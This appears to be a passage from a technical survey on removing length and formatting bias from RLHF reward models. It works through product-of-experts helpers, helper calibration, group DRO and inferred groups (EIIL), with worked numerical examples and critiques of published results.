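### Training both models on one loss

Shen and colleagues train the helper and the main model together, and their published loss updates both through the combined score, so it doesn't keep the helper's length weight at 0.847. If both models can use length, the loss depends only on the sum of their length weights. The fit would be equally good if the helper's weight were 0.847 and the main model's were 0, or the reverse.

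In the linear example, both length weights get the same gradient at every step, so under plain gradient descent from zero each model learns a share of the length weight proportional to its learning rate. Shen and colleagues write that the helper's rate is typically three times the main model's, which would leave the main model with a length weight of 0.212. But the rates they list for their experiments differ by a factor of only 1.6, which would leave it with 0.326, or 38% of the weight that ordinary training gives. Large networks with modern optimisers will not split the length cue this neatly, but nothing in the loss ensures that the helper learns all of it.

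A helper that reads the full text creates a worse problem, because the same split can apply to every cue. The main model's weights would then be 0.238 for content, 0.326 for length and 0.423 for formatting. These are the ordinary weights multiplied by 0.38, so the model would rank every pair exactly as the ordinary reward model does. Joint training changes the ranking only if the helper takes a larger share of the shortcut weight than of the content weight.

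Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' method avoids this ambiguity because the helper has its own loss, which drives its length weight to 0.847 regardless of what the main model learns. Shen and colleagues cite that method as the one they follow in training both parts at once, but they don't describe a separate loss for the helper.

### When length and formatting go together

The result changes when the two shortcuts are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs divide as follows:

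- length and formatting both favour the chosen response in 600 pairs;
- only length does in 100;
- only formatting does in 150;
- neither does in 150.

Length is still right in 70% of pairs and formatting in 75%, but the best combined weights have changed. When the two shortcuts agree, they are right in 600 pairs and wrong in 150, so their weights must add up to log(600/150) = 1.386. When they disagree, length is right in 100 pairs and formatting in 150, so the length weight minus the formatting weight must be log(100/150) = −0.405. Solving these two equations gives a weight of 0.490 for length and 0.896 for formatting.

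The longer response still wins 70% of the time, so a helper whose only input is length still learns a weight of 0.847, even though formatting accounts for some of those wins. The main model then has to learn a length weight of −0.357 to bring the total down to 0.490. After training, the developer drops the helper, and the main model prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. The same thing happens if longer responses tend to have better content, because the helper's length weight then includes some of the effect of content.

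Separate helpers for the two shortcuts overcorrect both, leaving the main model with weights of −0.357 on length and −0.203 on formatting. A single helper that takes both features would learn weights of 0.490 and 0.896, leaving the main model with zero weight on each. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose separate helpers to avoid learning relations between the biased features, but here the helper has to learn those relations.

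Clark and colleagues found a related overcorrection when they added a token to the start of each hypothesis. In 80% of the examples, the token indicated the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, it indicated a random label, and a second token, hidden from the helper, marked these examples. An unbiased model would give the indicated label an average probability of 33% in the random examples, but the debiased model gave it 22.5%. The debiased model had learned from the second token when the helper was likely to be wrong, and it subtracted the helper's expected contribution.

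To fix this, Clark and colleagues multiplied the helper's scores by a learned weight that depends on the input, much as ALBM later did with length and the prompt. This brought the probability to 34.5% and raised accuracy from 71.85% to 75.75%. But on some other datasets, training pushed the weight towards zero and the main model learned the bias. A penalty on low weights fixed that, but they had to tune its strength on the test data.

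### The 2023 experiment

Shen and colleagues used BLOOMZ, a language model with 560 million parameters, as the length expert alongside a main reward model with about 7 billion. They gave it no length feature and relied on its small size, a higher learning rate and random noise to confine it to length. The higher learning rate was meant to favour coarse patterns. They added the noise to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. This blurs which words a response contains but leaves their number unchanged, so it should damage the content signal more than the length signal.

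It is hard to take their printed formula literally:

combined reward = Softmax(log r_main + log r_helper)

Reward scores can be negative, as several averages in the paper's results are, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Clark and colleagues take logarithms of probabilities, which are never negative. The softmax is also odd. Applying it across the two responses would turn the scores into probabilities, so the gap could never exceed 1 and the loss could never fall below 0.313. The implementation probably adds scores or log-probabilities, as in the derivation above, but the formula is not enough to confirm this.

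They trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which contains human preferences about helpfulness and safety. They then discarded the helper and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies on the main model's scores. The table gives the average answer length on HH and the Pearson correlation between reward and length. Alpaca is an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA.

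| Model | Length before PPO | Length, ordinary reward | Length, debiased reward | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.277 | 0.221 |
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.393 | 0.299 |

Shen and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is probably characters, because they capped the policies' output at 512 tokens during training and the number next to a sample answer matches its character count. In each row, the debiased reward removed 51 to 59% of the growth in length that ordinary PPO caused. The correlations between reward and length fell by only 16 to 24%, so most of the link remained. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias only to some extent.

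Human annotators gave the debiased Alpaca policy a win rate of 57.47% against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.56%. Its human win rate against the model before PPO was lower, at 54.23%, which suggests that the annotators did not see ordinary PPO as an improvement on that model. Shen and colleagues used a limited number of samples for the human evaluation. With 200 comparisons, for example, sampling error alone would be about 3.5 points.

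They also write that their policies earn higher rewards with shorter answers, but their results are mixed. They scored the Alpaca policies on HH with five reward models, and four gave the debiased policy a slightly lower average than the ordinary one. Some of those reward models are themselves biased towards longer answers, so this is weak evidence against the method.

### What the helper had learned

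The most doubtful part of the method is the assumption that the helper ignores content. In an ablation with BLOOMZ, the best debiased main model ranked 67.53% of HH test pairs correctly, and its "bias-only" expert ranked 66.58% correctly, close to the ordinary reward model's 66.94%.

A rule that prefers the longer response would do much worse. It would be right in 58% of the dialogue pairs that Zhao and colleagues used to test FiMi-RM, and in 56 to 63% of the pairs in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. For HH itself, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports average lengths of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, and concludes that length alone cannot separate the two. These averages don't show how often the longer response was chosen, but they make a rate near 67% very unlikely.

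The noise did little to restrict the helper. Shen and colleagues label the rows of their ablation as if each component had been removed, but their text describes the gains from adding it. If the text is right, noise lowered the helper's accuracy from 66.73% to 66.58%. If noise had erased the meaning of the words, accuracy should have fallen to roughly what length alone can achieve. If the labels are right, 66.58% is the accuracy of a helper without noise, and the ablation doesn't report accuracy for the noisy one.

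The helper in the ablation may not have been small either. In a separate test of model size, Shen and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.4% for a helper with 560 million parameters and 66.7% for one with 7.1 billion. The larger helper's accuracy is close to the ablation's figure. The smaller helper's accuracy would fit a length rule much better, but the main model tested with it reached only 57.1%. At all four sizes tested, the helper's accuracy was within one point of the main model's.

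Some of the helper's extra accuracy could still come from length. HH mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests, and Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model favoured short answers. A helper that reads the prompt could learn to favour long answers for ordinary questions and short refusals for harmful requests. Both would be length rules, which a developer might want to remove.

Tone is another likely source. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray*, rejected responses in HH reach extreme toxicity scores more often than chosen ones. A small model can easily detect a few abusive words, but in a dataset about harmlessness, those words are also part of what annotators had to judge. The helper would then be learning content. In 2019, when a classifier that ignored word order reached 81.2% on language inference, He and colleagues warned that such a score does not come from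 bias alone, because the words also carry meaning.

Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that their weak helper had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis and the two sentences shared many words. On HANS, the helper got 99.80% of examples right where shared words pointed to the correct answer and 0.44% where they misled, so it almost always followed that shortcut. The equivalent test for a length helper is to measure its accuracy on aligned and conflicting pairs separately. A pure length rule would score 100% on aligned pairs and 0% on conflicting ones. An overall accuracy of 66.58% doesn't show how close the helper came to that.

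Another result suggests that the two experts overlap. Shen and colleagues trained an Alpaca policy on the helper's scores alone. On a second dataset, rm-static, both debiased reward models scored this policy above the one trained on debiased rewards, by 3.845 to 3.428 for the LLaMA version and 1.232 to 0.968 for BLOOMZ. So the debiased models still rewarded much of what the helper rewarded. Some of that was probably not quality, because a fifth reward model, based on GPT-J, scored the helper's policy below the debiased one, by 0.152 to 0.289. On HH, the two debiased models ranked the policies in opposite orders.

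The near-equal accuracies fit the joint-training calculation, in which a helper that can read everything learns part of every cue. The main model's correlation with length did fall, so the cues were not split perfectly evenly. Shen and colleagues therefore have some evidence that the method reduces length bias, but little evidence that the helper learned mainly length.

### Scores on newer models

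Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the method as a baseline in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Their own method, DIR, trains the reward model to hold less information about a named bias. They trained policies from two Llama models and measured their average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding; their win rate against the starting model on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations; and their length-controlled win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. They list Skywork, a popular public reward model, separately from the length-debiased ones.

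| Test | Starting model | Skywork | Shen and colleagues | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.31% | 63.14% | 66.20% |
| Nine benchmarks | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 56.94% | 57.85% | 59.25% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.25% | 51.25% | 56.88% |
| MT-Bench | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 49.38% | 48.75% | 56.25% |
| AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.21% | 11.41% | 19.66% |
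| AlpacaEval | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 3.93% | 3.28% | 5.46% |

On the nine benchmarks, the method of Shen and colleagues raised the average by 0.31 points from a baseline of 62.83%, and by 2.17 points from a baseline of 55.68%. The first gain comes almost entirely from TriviaQA, a trivia test, where accuracy rose by 15.77 points; accuracy fell on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The second gain was spread across more benchmarks, and only DIR had a higher average in that comparison. AlpacaEval is the more relevant test because it corrects for length, and the method did worse than Skywork on it with both starting models.

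Li and colleagues compared the method with their own and may not have tested the same helper. They describe the method as adding a second output that predicts a length score, whereas Shen and colleagues used a separate language model with noisy input.

Their training data are also a poor fit for the method. Counting the prompt, the chosen responses average 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, but an ordinary reward model trained on these pairs tended to give longer responses higher rewards on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.533. A helper trained on the preference labels learns whatever length preference those labels contain. If it learns from these pairs that shorter responses win, subtracting its contribution makes the main model reward length more. FiMi-RM instead fits its helper to the reward model's own scores, so the helper can learn a length bias that the labels don't show.

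## When the biased model is overconfident

In the running example, the main model's length weight is zero only because the frozen helper's 70% confidence in the longer response matches how often that response wins. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the debiased model is affected when the helper's confidence is wrong. They worked with classifiers, two years before Shen and colleagues applied product-of-experts training to preference pairs.

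### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | C = c) = c

for almost every c between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and C the model's confidence. This is a property of groups of predictions, so no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Suppose a helper ranks 1,000 preference pairs. On 600 of them its confidence is 90%, and it gets 420 (70%) right. On the other 400 its confidence is 60%, and it gets 240 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

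The helper's accuracy would still be 66% if its confidence on the first group were 70% instead of 90%, because accuracy depends only on which response the helper prefers. Calibration also depends on how large its log-odds are, and product-of-experts training adds those log-odds to the main model's score.

### How the error reaches the main model

Suppose that, between two responses that differ only in length, the longer one wins with odds of 7 to 3, but the biased model gives it odds of 9 to 1. The combined model has to fit the labels, so the main model must multiply the biased model's odds by (7/3) / (9/1) = 7/27. On its own, the main model then gives the longer response a 20.6% chance of winning, instead of the 50% it would give if the biased model were calibrated.

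For a true rate q and a helper's probability p, the main model's best length weight is

log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))

When the helper is overconfident, the weight is negative, so the main model prefers shorter responses. An underconfident helper makes the weight positive, which leaves some of the original bias. Overconfidence is more dangerous because the weight falls without limit as p approaches 1. At worst, an underconfident helper gives 50% to everything, and the main model then gets ordinary training.

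Xiong and colleagues prove that debiasing performance falls as the helper's calibration error grows, once that error has passed a threshold. Write e for the calibration error, s for the strength of the bias and a for how certain the real signal is. Their result then has the form

if e > t(s, a), debiasing performance decreases as e increases

where t is the threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't condemn every small error.

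A calculation much simpler than their proof shows where such a threshold comes from. Keep only two cues, content and length, independent given the label. With a calibrated helper the main model ranks pairs by content alone. An overconfident helper gives it a negative length weight, which changes no ranking until it outweighs the content weight. That happens when

p / (1 − p) > q / (1 − q) × a / (1 − a)

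where a is now the share of pairs in which content points to the chosen response.

| Longer response wins | Better content wins | Highest harmless helper probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 81.3% | 11.3 points |
| 85% | 65% | 91.3% | 6.3 points |
| 70% | 80% | 90.3% | 20.3 points |

A stronger bias leaves less room for error in the helper's probability, while a clearer content signal leaves more room. Past the threshold, this toy model switches abruptly from ranking by content to ranking by shortness. If differences in content varied in size, shortness would outweigh the smallest ones first, and performance would fall gradually.

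### Reliability diagrams and the remedy

A reliability diagram shows whether a real helper has this problem. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. In the example above, the first group would be at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

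Xiong and colleagues drew these diagrams for bias-only models on MNLI, a large language inference dataset, and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model judges a claim against evidence. On both datasets, the bias-only models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Such models can also be underconfident, as was one that received only the hypothesis.

The remedy adds one step to the usual procedure. The developer trains the biased model as before, corrects its probabilities, then freezes it and trains the main model. The correction needs examples with ordinary labels but no bias labels, so it can be used when nobody has annotated the shortcut.

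The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the helper's log-odds by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. For example, T = 2.197 / 0.847 = 2.59 lowers a probability of 90% to 70%. Scaling doesn't change which response the helper scores higher in each pair. A single T can't correct a helper that is overconfident about large length differences and underconfident about small ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out that it also can't correct a probability the helper has already rounded to exactly 1, because the log-odds are then infinite.

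Xiong and colleagues also used Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that can change which label a model ranks highest. It changed the biased models' accuracy as well as their confidence, so calibration alone may not explain the gains from this method.

On both tasks, debiasing with a calibrated helper beat the same debiasing without calibration on test sets where the shortcut misleads. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023), which used the method as a baseline, reports that it scored 84.1% on ordinary MNLI test data and 70.7% on HANS, the shared-words test. On FEVER, it scored 87.1% on ordinary data and 65.9% on the balanced test set. Clark and colleagues had reached 67.92% on HANS without calibration, but the two figures come from papers with different implementations, so the 2.8-point difference can't be attributed entirely to calibration.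 Xiong and colleagues got inconsistent results in further experiments on images.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) had already softened its helper for a different reason, to let the main model learn from more of the data towards the end of training. It raises the helper's probabilities to a power that shrinks during training, then rescales them to sum to 1. With two possible labels, this multiplies the log-odds by that power, which is temperature scaling with T equal to one over the power. However, the schedule is fixed and doesn't depend on the helper's accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that the main model may pick the bias up again.

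*Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, found that a "perfect" bias model pushes the main model to avoid correct answers on biased examples altogether. The study compressed the bias model's probabilities into a range of 0 to 0.2 for one debiasing method and 0 to 0.1 for another, and tuned the range using the debiased model's validation results. Its bias models were trained only on the part of the data where models did better, which can easily make them overconfident. For example, a length-bias model trained only on pairs where the longer response won would learn that the longer response always wins.

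### A 90% helper in the running example

In the full three-cue example, ordinary training gives length a weight of 0.847. If the frozen helper gives the longer response 90%, its length weight is 2.197, and the main model's best length weight is

0.847 − 2.197 = −1.350

The weights on content and formatting stay at 0.619 and 1.099, so length now has the largest weight in absolute size, and it has the wrong sign. The table shows how the main model ranks the 1,000 pairs after the developer drops the helper.

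| Helper's probability for the longer response | Main model's length weight | Chosen response longer (700 pairs) | Chosen response shorter (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as no helper) | 0.847 | 91.3% | 48.8% | 78.5% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | −1.350 | 48.8% | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| 95% | −2.097 | 0% | 100% | 30% |

With the 90% helper, accuracy rises from 48.8% to 91.3% on the conflicting pairs and falls from 91.3% to 48.8% on the others. Both models rank by majority vote among the three cues, but in the new one the length cue favours the *shorter* response. A developer who checked only the conflicting pairs might well conclude that the debiasing had worked.

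The group the model gets entirely wrong also changes, growing from 75 pairs to 175. It now consists of the pairs in which the chosen response is longer but has less formatting, whatever its content.

Any helper probability between 59.1% and 79.0% gives the same rankings as the calibrated helper, because formatting still outweighs content and length together. Above 92.9%, the main model always ranks the shorter response first.

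### What carries over to reward models

The theorem and the gains on language inference and fact-checking concern classifiers. The algebra also applies to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss on a preference pair is a two-way classification loss. The −1.350 is therefore a sound result for a frozen helper and independent cues. The claim that a large reward model trained on real preferences would end up near its own equivalent of that number is an inference and has not been measured here.

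The threshold is less reassuring for a reward model than for a classifier, because a classifier's accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, while a policy also responds to the size of the scores. With the usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies that model's odds between two responses by e^(reward difference / β). Ferrara and colleagues use this relation to work out the effect of part of a bias moving into the reward.

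Suppose the length helper gives 72% instead of 70%. The main model's length weight becomes −0.097, which changes no ranking in the example, so a ranking benchmark would not reveal the error. But at β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of writing the longer of two otherwise equal responses fall to 38% of what they were.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have calibrated a frozen bias-only model on preference pairs before using it to debias a reward model. Recent work shows that calibration tools work on this kind of data, but it measures the calibration of the main reward model instead. *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 2.76% on the style-matched pairs of RM-Bench, after fitting two parameters on half of the data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 5.18% for its best model on RewardBench and 26.72% for its baseline.

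The closest test is BA-DPO, in which Ferrara and colleagues add a learned bias term to the score gap in Direct Preference Optimization. This term acts as the helper and, in its simplest form, is a single number for each attribute. They tried it on a dataset of answers signed with names, in which they had planted biases of known size. For names coded as Black, the favoured side won at log-odds of 0.70, but the smaller of their two models learned a value of 0.62 to 0.68. The rest of the bias stayed in the policy, as expected from the arithmetic for an underconfident helper.

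Ferrara and colleagues' results on length suggest that calibration isn't enough by itself. In MultiPref, the corpus with real annotators, the longer response wins at log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. A length-only helper calibrated on those labels would have a weight of 0.99. The value BA-DPO learned jointly with the policy was lower, at 0.77 to 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.69 to 0.71 in the larger one. They explain that using 0.99 means counting every win by the longer response as bias, including wins it earned by being better.

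A helper frozen at 0.99 would therefore make the policy's own length weight 0.18 to 0.30 lower than joint training would, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities. This is the same overcorrection as in the earlier example where length and formatting were correlated. The lower numbers aren't the "true" bias either, since preference labels cannot determine its overall level.

A preference for short answers is also poor evidence that the biased model was overconfident, because other corrections produce it too. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, which builds a fixed length correction into the objective, and found that the policy's implied reward had come to favour the shorter response. *One Bias After Another* traces the penalty on wordy answers in several recent reward models to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for them. To tell whether the biased model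 was overconfident, a developer has to compare its confidence with its accuracy on held-out pairs.

That check is simple for a helper that receives only a length. A helper that reads the full text may have memorised some of the main model's training pairs, and it can be far more confident on those than on held-out pairs. A temperature fitted on held-out pairs would then be too low for the memorised ones. Developers could avoid this by splitting the data and scoring each part with a helper trained on the rest. The method of Shen and colleagues allows neither step, because it trains the helper and the main model at the same time.

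## Groups inferred from a biased reference model

Grouping requires less of the biased model than product-of-experts training does, because it uses only the model's rankings, not its confidence. Two length-only models, one giving the longer response a 90% chance of being preferred and the other a calibrated 70%, rank every pair the same way, so they produce the same aligned and conflicting groups. The harder questions are how training should use the groups and whether the biased model has identified the right ones.

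### Minimising the largest group loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a training method for known groups called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group can do badly without affecting the total much. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

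minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. The solution also protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group in it.

The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group, and the weights sum to 1. It alternates between two updates:

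q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g), then rescale the weights to sum to 1

θ ← θ − learning rate × Σ q_g × (gradient of L_g)

The step size η controls how fast the weights change. A group whose loss stays high gains weight at every step, and the model then learns more from it.

Sagawa and colleagues defined a group for each combination of label and shortcut. In the language inference dataset MNLI, one group contained the contradictions without a negation word. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, one group contained the water birds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender. The table gives accuracy on the group of test examples where each model was least accurate.

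| Dataset | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but did almost nothing on the other two datasets. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so group DRO has no worst group to favour. Early stopping ends training while the losses still differ between groups. A strong penalty on large parameters had the same effect on the two image tasks but not on MNLI. Large reward models can also memorise their training pairs, so developers who apply group DRO to them probably have to stop training early too.

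All of this requires a group label for every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the validation data needs group labels too.

### Preference pairs with known groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, carried the same idea over to preference data. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is the same as that of an unrelated and better-known algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization.) They replace L_g with the Direct Preference Optimization loss in group g. Each step draws one pair. If the pair comes from group g, which holds N_g of the N pairs, and has loss ℓ, the group's weight changes by

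α_g ← α_g × exp(η × ℓ × N / N_g)

followed by rescaling. The factor N / N_g makes up for the fact that pairs from small groups come up less often, and the gradient step uses the same factor. For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the averaged policy's worst-group loss approaches the best possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

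Ramesh and colleagues grouped people by country. They trained Google's Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Averaged over five runs, the robust version of a related squared loss had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary version. It did this by raising the weights of two countries on which the model had done badly from the start. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that minimising the worst loss can lower average performance.

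Their method also adds the group to the prompt, which is reasonable for countries because the developer knows a user's country before the model answers. Adding the group would ruin a method based on aligned and conflicting pairs, because the shorter response always wins in a conflicting pair, so the reward model could identify the winner from the group and the two lengths. Such a method can use the groups to set training weights, but the reward model must never receive them as input.

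More recent work on reward models still often assumes that the groups are known. *PAFO* (2026) relies on group labels to train specialised reward models for minority groups of users. When the bias is about length, a script can assign the groups. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits its preference pairs by whether the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, draws a more balanced sample from the two parts, and adds a length penalty to the reward model's loss.

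### Searching for the most revealing split

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces EIIL, a method for finding useful groups when none are supplied. A developer first trains a reference model normally, expecting it to learn the shortcut. A search then divides the training data into two groups so that the relationship between the reference model's outputs and the correct labels differs as much as possible between them. Finally, the developer uses those groups to train a new model from scratch with group DRO or a similar method.

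The search rests on a condition called environment invariance, where an environment is another name for a group:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, group 1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, group 2]

Φ(x) is what the model extracts from the input x, and y is the label. Among examples with the same Φ(x), a given label should be just as likely in one group as in the other. A model that relies on what people value should meet this condition in any reasonable grouping. The search is for a grouping in which the biased reference model violates the condition as much as possible.

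EIIL measures the violation by how much a group's loss would change if the reference model's scores were all scaled up slightly. The length-only model in the running example scores each pair 0.847 in favour of the longer response. Scaling up its scores lowers the loss on each of the 700 aligned pairs at a rate of 0.847 × 0.3 = 0.254, and raises the loss on each of the 300 conflicting pairs at a rate of 0.847 × 0.7 = 0.593. Across all 1,000 pairs these effects cancel, since 700 × 0.254 and 300 × 0.593 both come to 178. They also cancel within each group if the pairs are split by formatting, and very nearly cancel if the split is random. The groups' effects add up to the largest possible total when one group contains all the aligned pairs and the other contains all the conflicting pairs.

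Creager and colleagues prove the general result (Proposition 1) that if the reference model relies only on the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one group and those where it disagrees in the other. The shortcut is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so the two expected values in the condition are 1 and 0, and no split can produce a larger difference. The search therefore recovers the missing bias labels from the ordinary labels alone.

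Creager and colleagues offer a shortcut that can fail on preference pairs. Among examples with similar reference scores, it puts those with positive labels in one group and those with negative labels in the other. In a dataset of pairs, "positive" may mean only that the annotator chose the response listed first, so the groups would reflect the arbitrary order of the responses. Splitting by whether the reference model ranks a pair correctly avoids this problem.

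### What the inferred groups achieved

In the first test, the model had to predict whether coloured handwritten digits were below five. Creager and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one set of training images and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 13.8% accuracy on the test images. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalises a model if different groups would need different final classifiers, reached 65.5% with the two original training sets as its groups and 68.4% with the groups that EIIL inferred.

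The inferred groups beat the real ones because colour's reliability differs more between them. In the original sets, it differs by only ten percentage points, which gives IRM a weak signal. Inferring the groups raises that difference towards 100 points.

Creager and colleagues passed the inferred groups to group DRO on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not.

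| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| EIIL groups | 96.9% | 78.7% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| True groups | 96.6% | 84.6% | 89.0% | 69.8% |

In both cases, inferred groups gave most of the benefit of true ones. But for CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The experiment therefore shows that EIIL can work without group labels on the training set, but a developer with no bias labels at all would need another way to choose the settings.

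On Waterbirds, the reference model worked better when it was only partly trained. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as the background early, so a reference model stopped early relies more on that shortcut.

### When the reference model has learned content

Proposition 1 assumes a reference model that uses only the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested that assumption by varying the share of digit labels that were flipped. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape, so the reference model learns colour, and EIIL matches or beats IRM with the original groups. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, shape is the better cue, so the reference model learns shape. Ordinary training then does well, but EIIL fails because its search has found groups in which shape is unreliable.

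When the trained reference model was replaced with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every level of label noise. This is the best evidence in the study for restricting the reference model's input, for example to length alone, instead of relying on training to give it the right bias.

An unrestricted reference model can go badly wrong, as the running example shows. The ordinary three-cue reward model ranks 785 pairs correctly and 215 wrongly. Suppose a developer uses these two sets of pairs as the groups and gives each group equal weight. The table shows how often each cue points to the chosen response.

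| Cue | 785 pairs ranked correctly | 215 pairs ranked wrongly | Both groups, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76.6% | 22.7% | 49.6% |
| Length | 81.4% | 28.5% | 54.9% |
| Formatting | 85.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% |

Content was originally the weakest cue, and it no longer predicts the label by itself, although both shortcuts still do. The procedure treated content as a third shortcut because the reference model relied on it too.

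The BLOOMZ helper that Shen and colleagues used as a length expert would probably be a poor reference model, because it ranked about as many pairs correctly as the main model did. Its errors are therefore unlikely to identify the pairs where length is a misleading cue.

### The 700 and 300 pairs

A length-only reference model avoids that problem. It separates the running example's 700 aligned pairs from its 300 conflicting pairs, and group DRO can then train the main reward model on these two groups. The table compares the result with ordinary training.

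| Training | Loss, 700 aligned | Loss, 300 conflicting | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.290 | 0.890 | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| Group DRO | 0.528 | 0.528 | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary model's loss on the conflicting pairs is higher than the 0.693 of a model that gives every response a 50% chance. If the group weights start out equal and η is 1, a single update based on these losses raises the conflicting group's weight from 50% to 64.6%. With these group weights, the best length weight is −0.600, and the main model starts to prefer shorter responses. The aligned group then has the higher loss, so the next updates move weight back to it. The two losses are equal when each group has half the weight. The longer response is then the chosen one in exactly half of the weighted data, and the main model's length weight is zero.

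Reweighting the groups leaves the weight on formatting at 1.099 and the weight on content at 0.619. Formatting points to the chosen response in 525 of the 700 aligned pairs and 225 of the 300 conflicting ones, which is 75% of each, so it is right 75% of the time in any mixture of the two groups. *TPO* (2026) notes that group DRO in preference optimization changes how much each group counts but not the distribution within each group. Here the bias towards formatting lies entirely within the groups.

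The main reward model therefore ranks by formatting alone, as it did with a calibrated length helper in product-of-experts training. Worst-group accuracy across the two length groups has risen from 48.8% to 75%, so a developer who tests only for length bias would conclude that the debiasing had fully worked.

Methods that look for invariance do no better. Formatting has the same relation to the label in both groups, so it satisfies the invariance condition just as content does. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) studies the same problem in regression and relies on the assumption that adding spurious predictors introduces associations that differ between environments. Formatting violates that assumption in the running example.

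### When length and formatting go together

In the correlated version of the earlier example, length and formatting both favour the chosen response in 600 pairs, only length does in 100, only formatting in 150, and neither in 150. Content remains independent of both. The length-only model still produces groups of 700 and 300, but formatting now favours the chosen response in 600 of the 700 aligned pairs (85.7%) and 150 of the 300 conflicting ones (50%).

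This helps an invariance method such as IRM. Formatting was not named as a shortcut, but it correlates with the one that was, so formatting alone now has a different relation to the label in each group, and IRM's penalty discourages the model from using it.

Group DRO gets much less out of it. With equal weights, formatting is right 67.9% of the time instead of 75%, which looks like progress. But the main model can still see length, and its best formatting weight is unchanged:

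½ × log((600 × 150) / (100 × 150)) = 0.896

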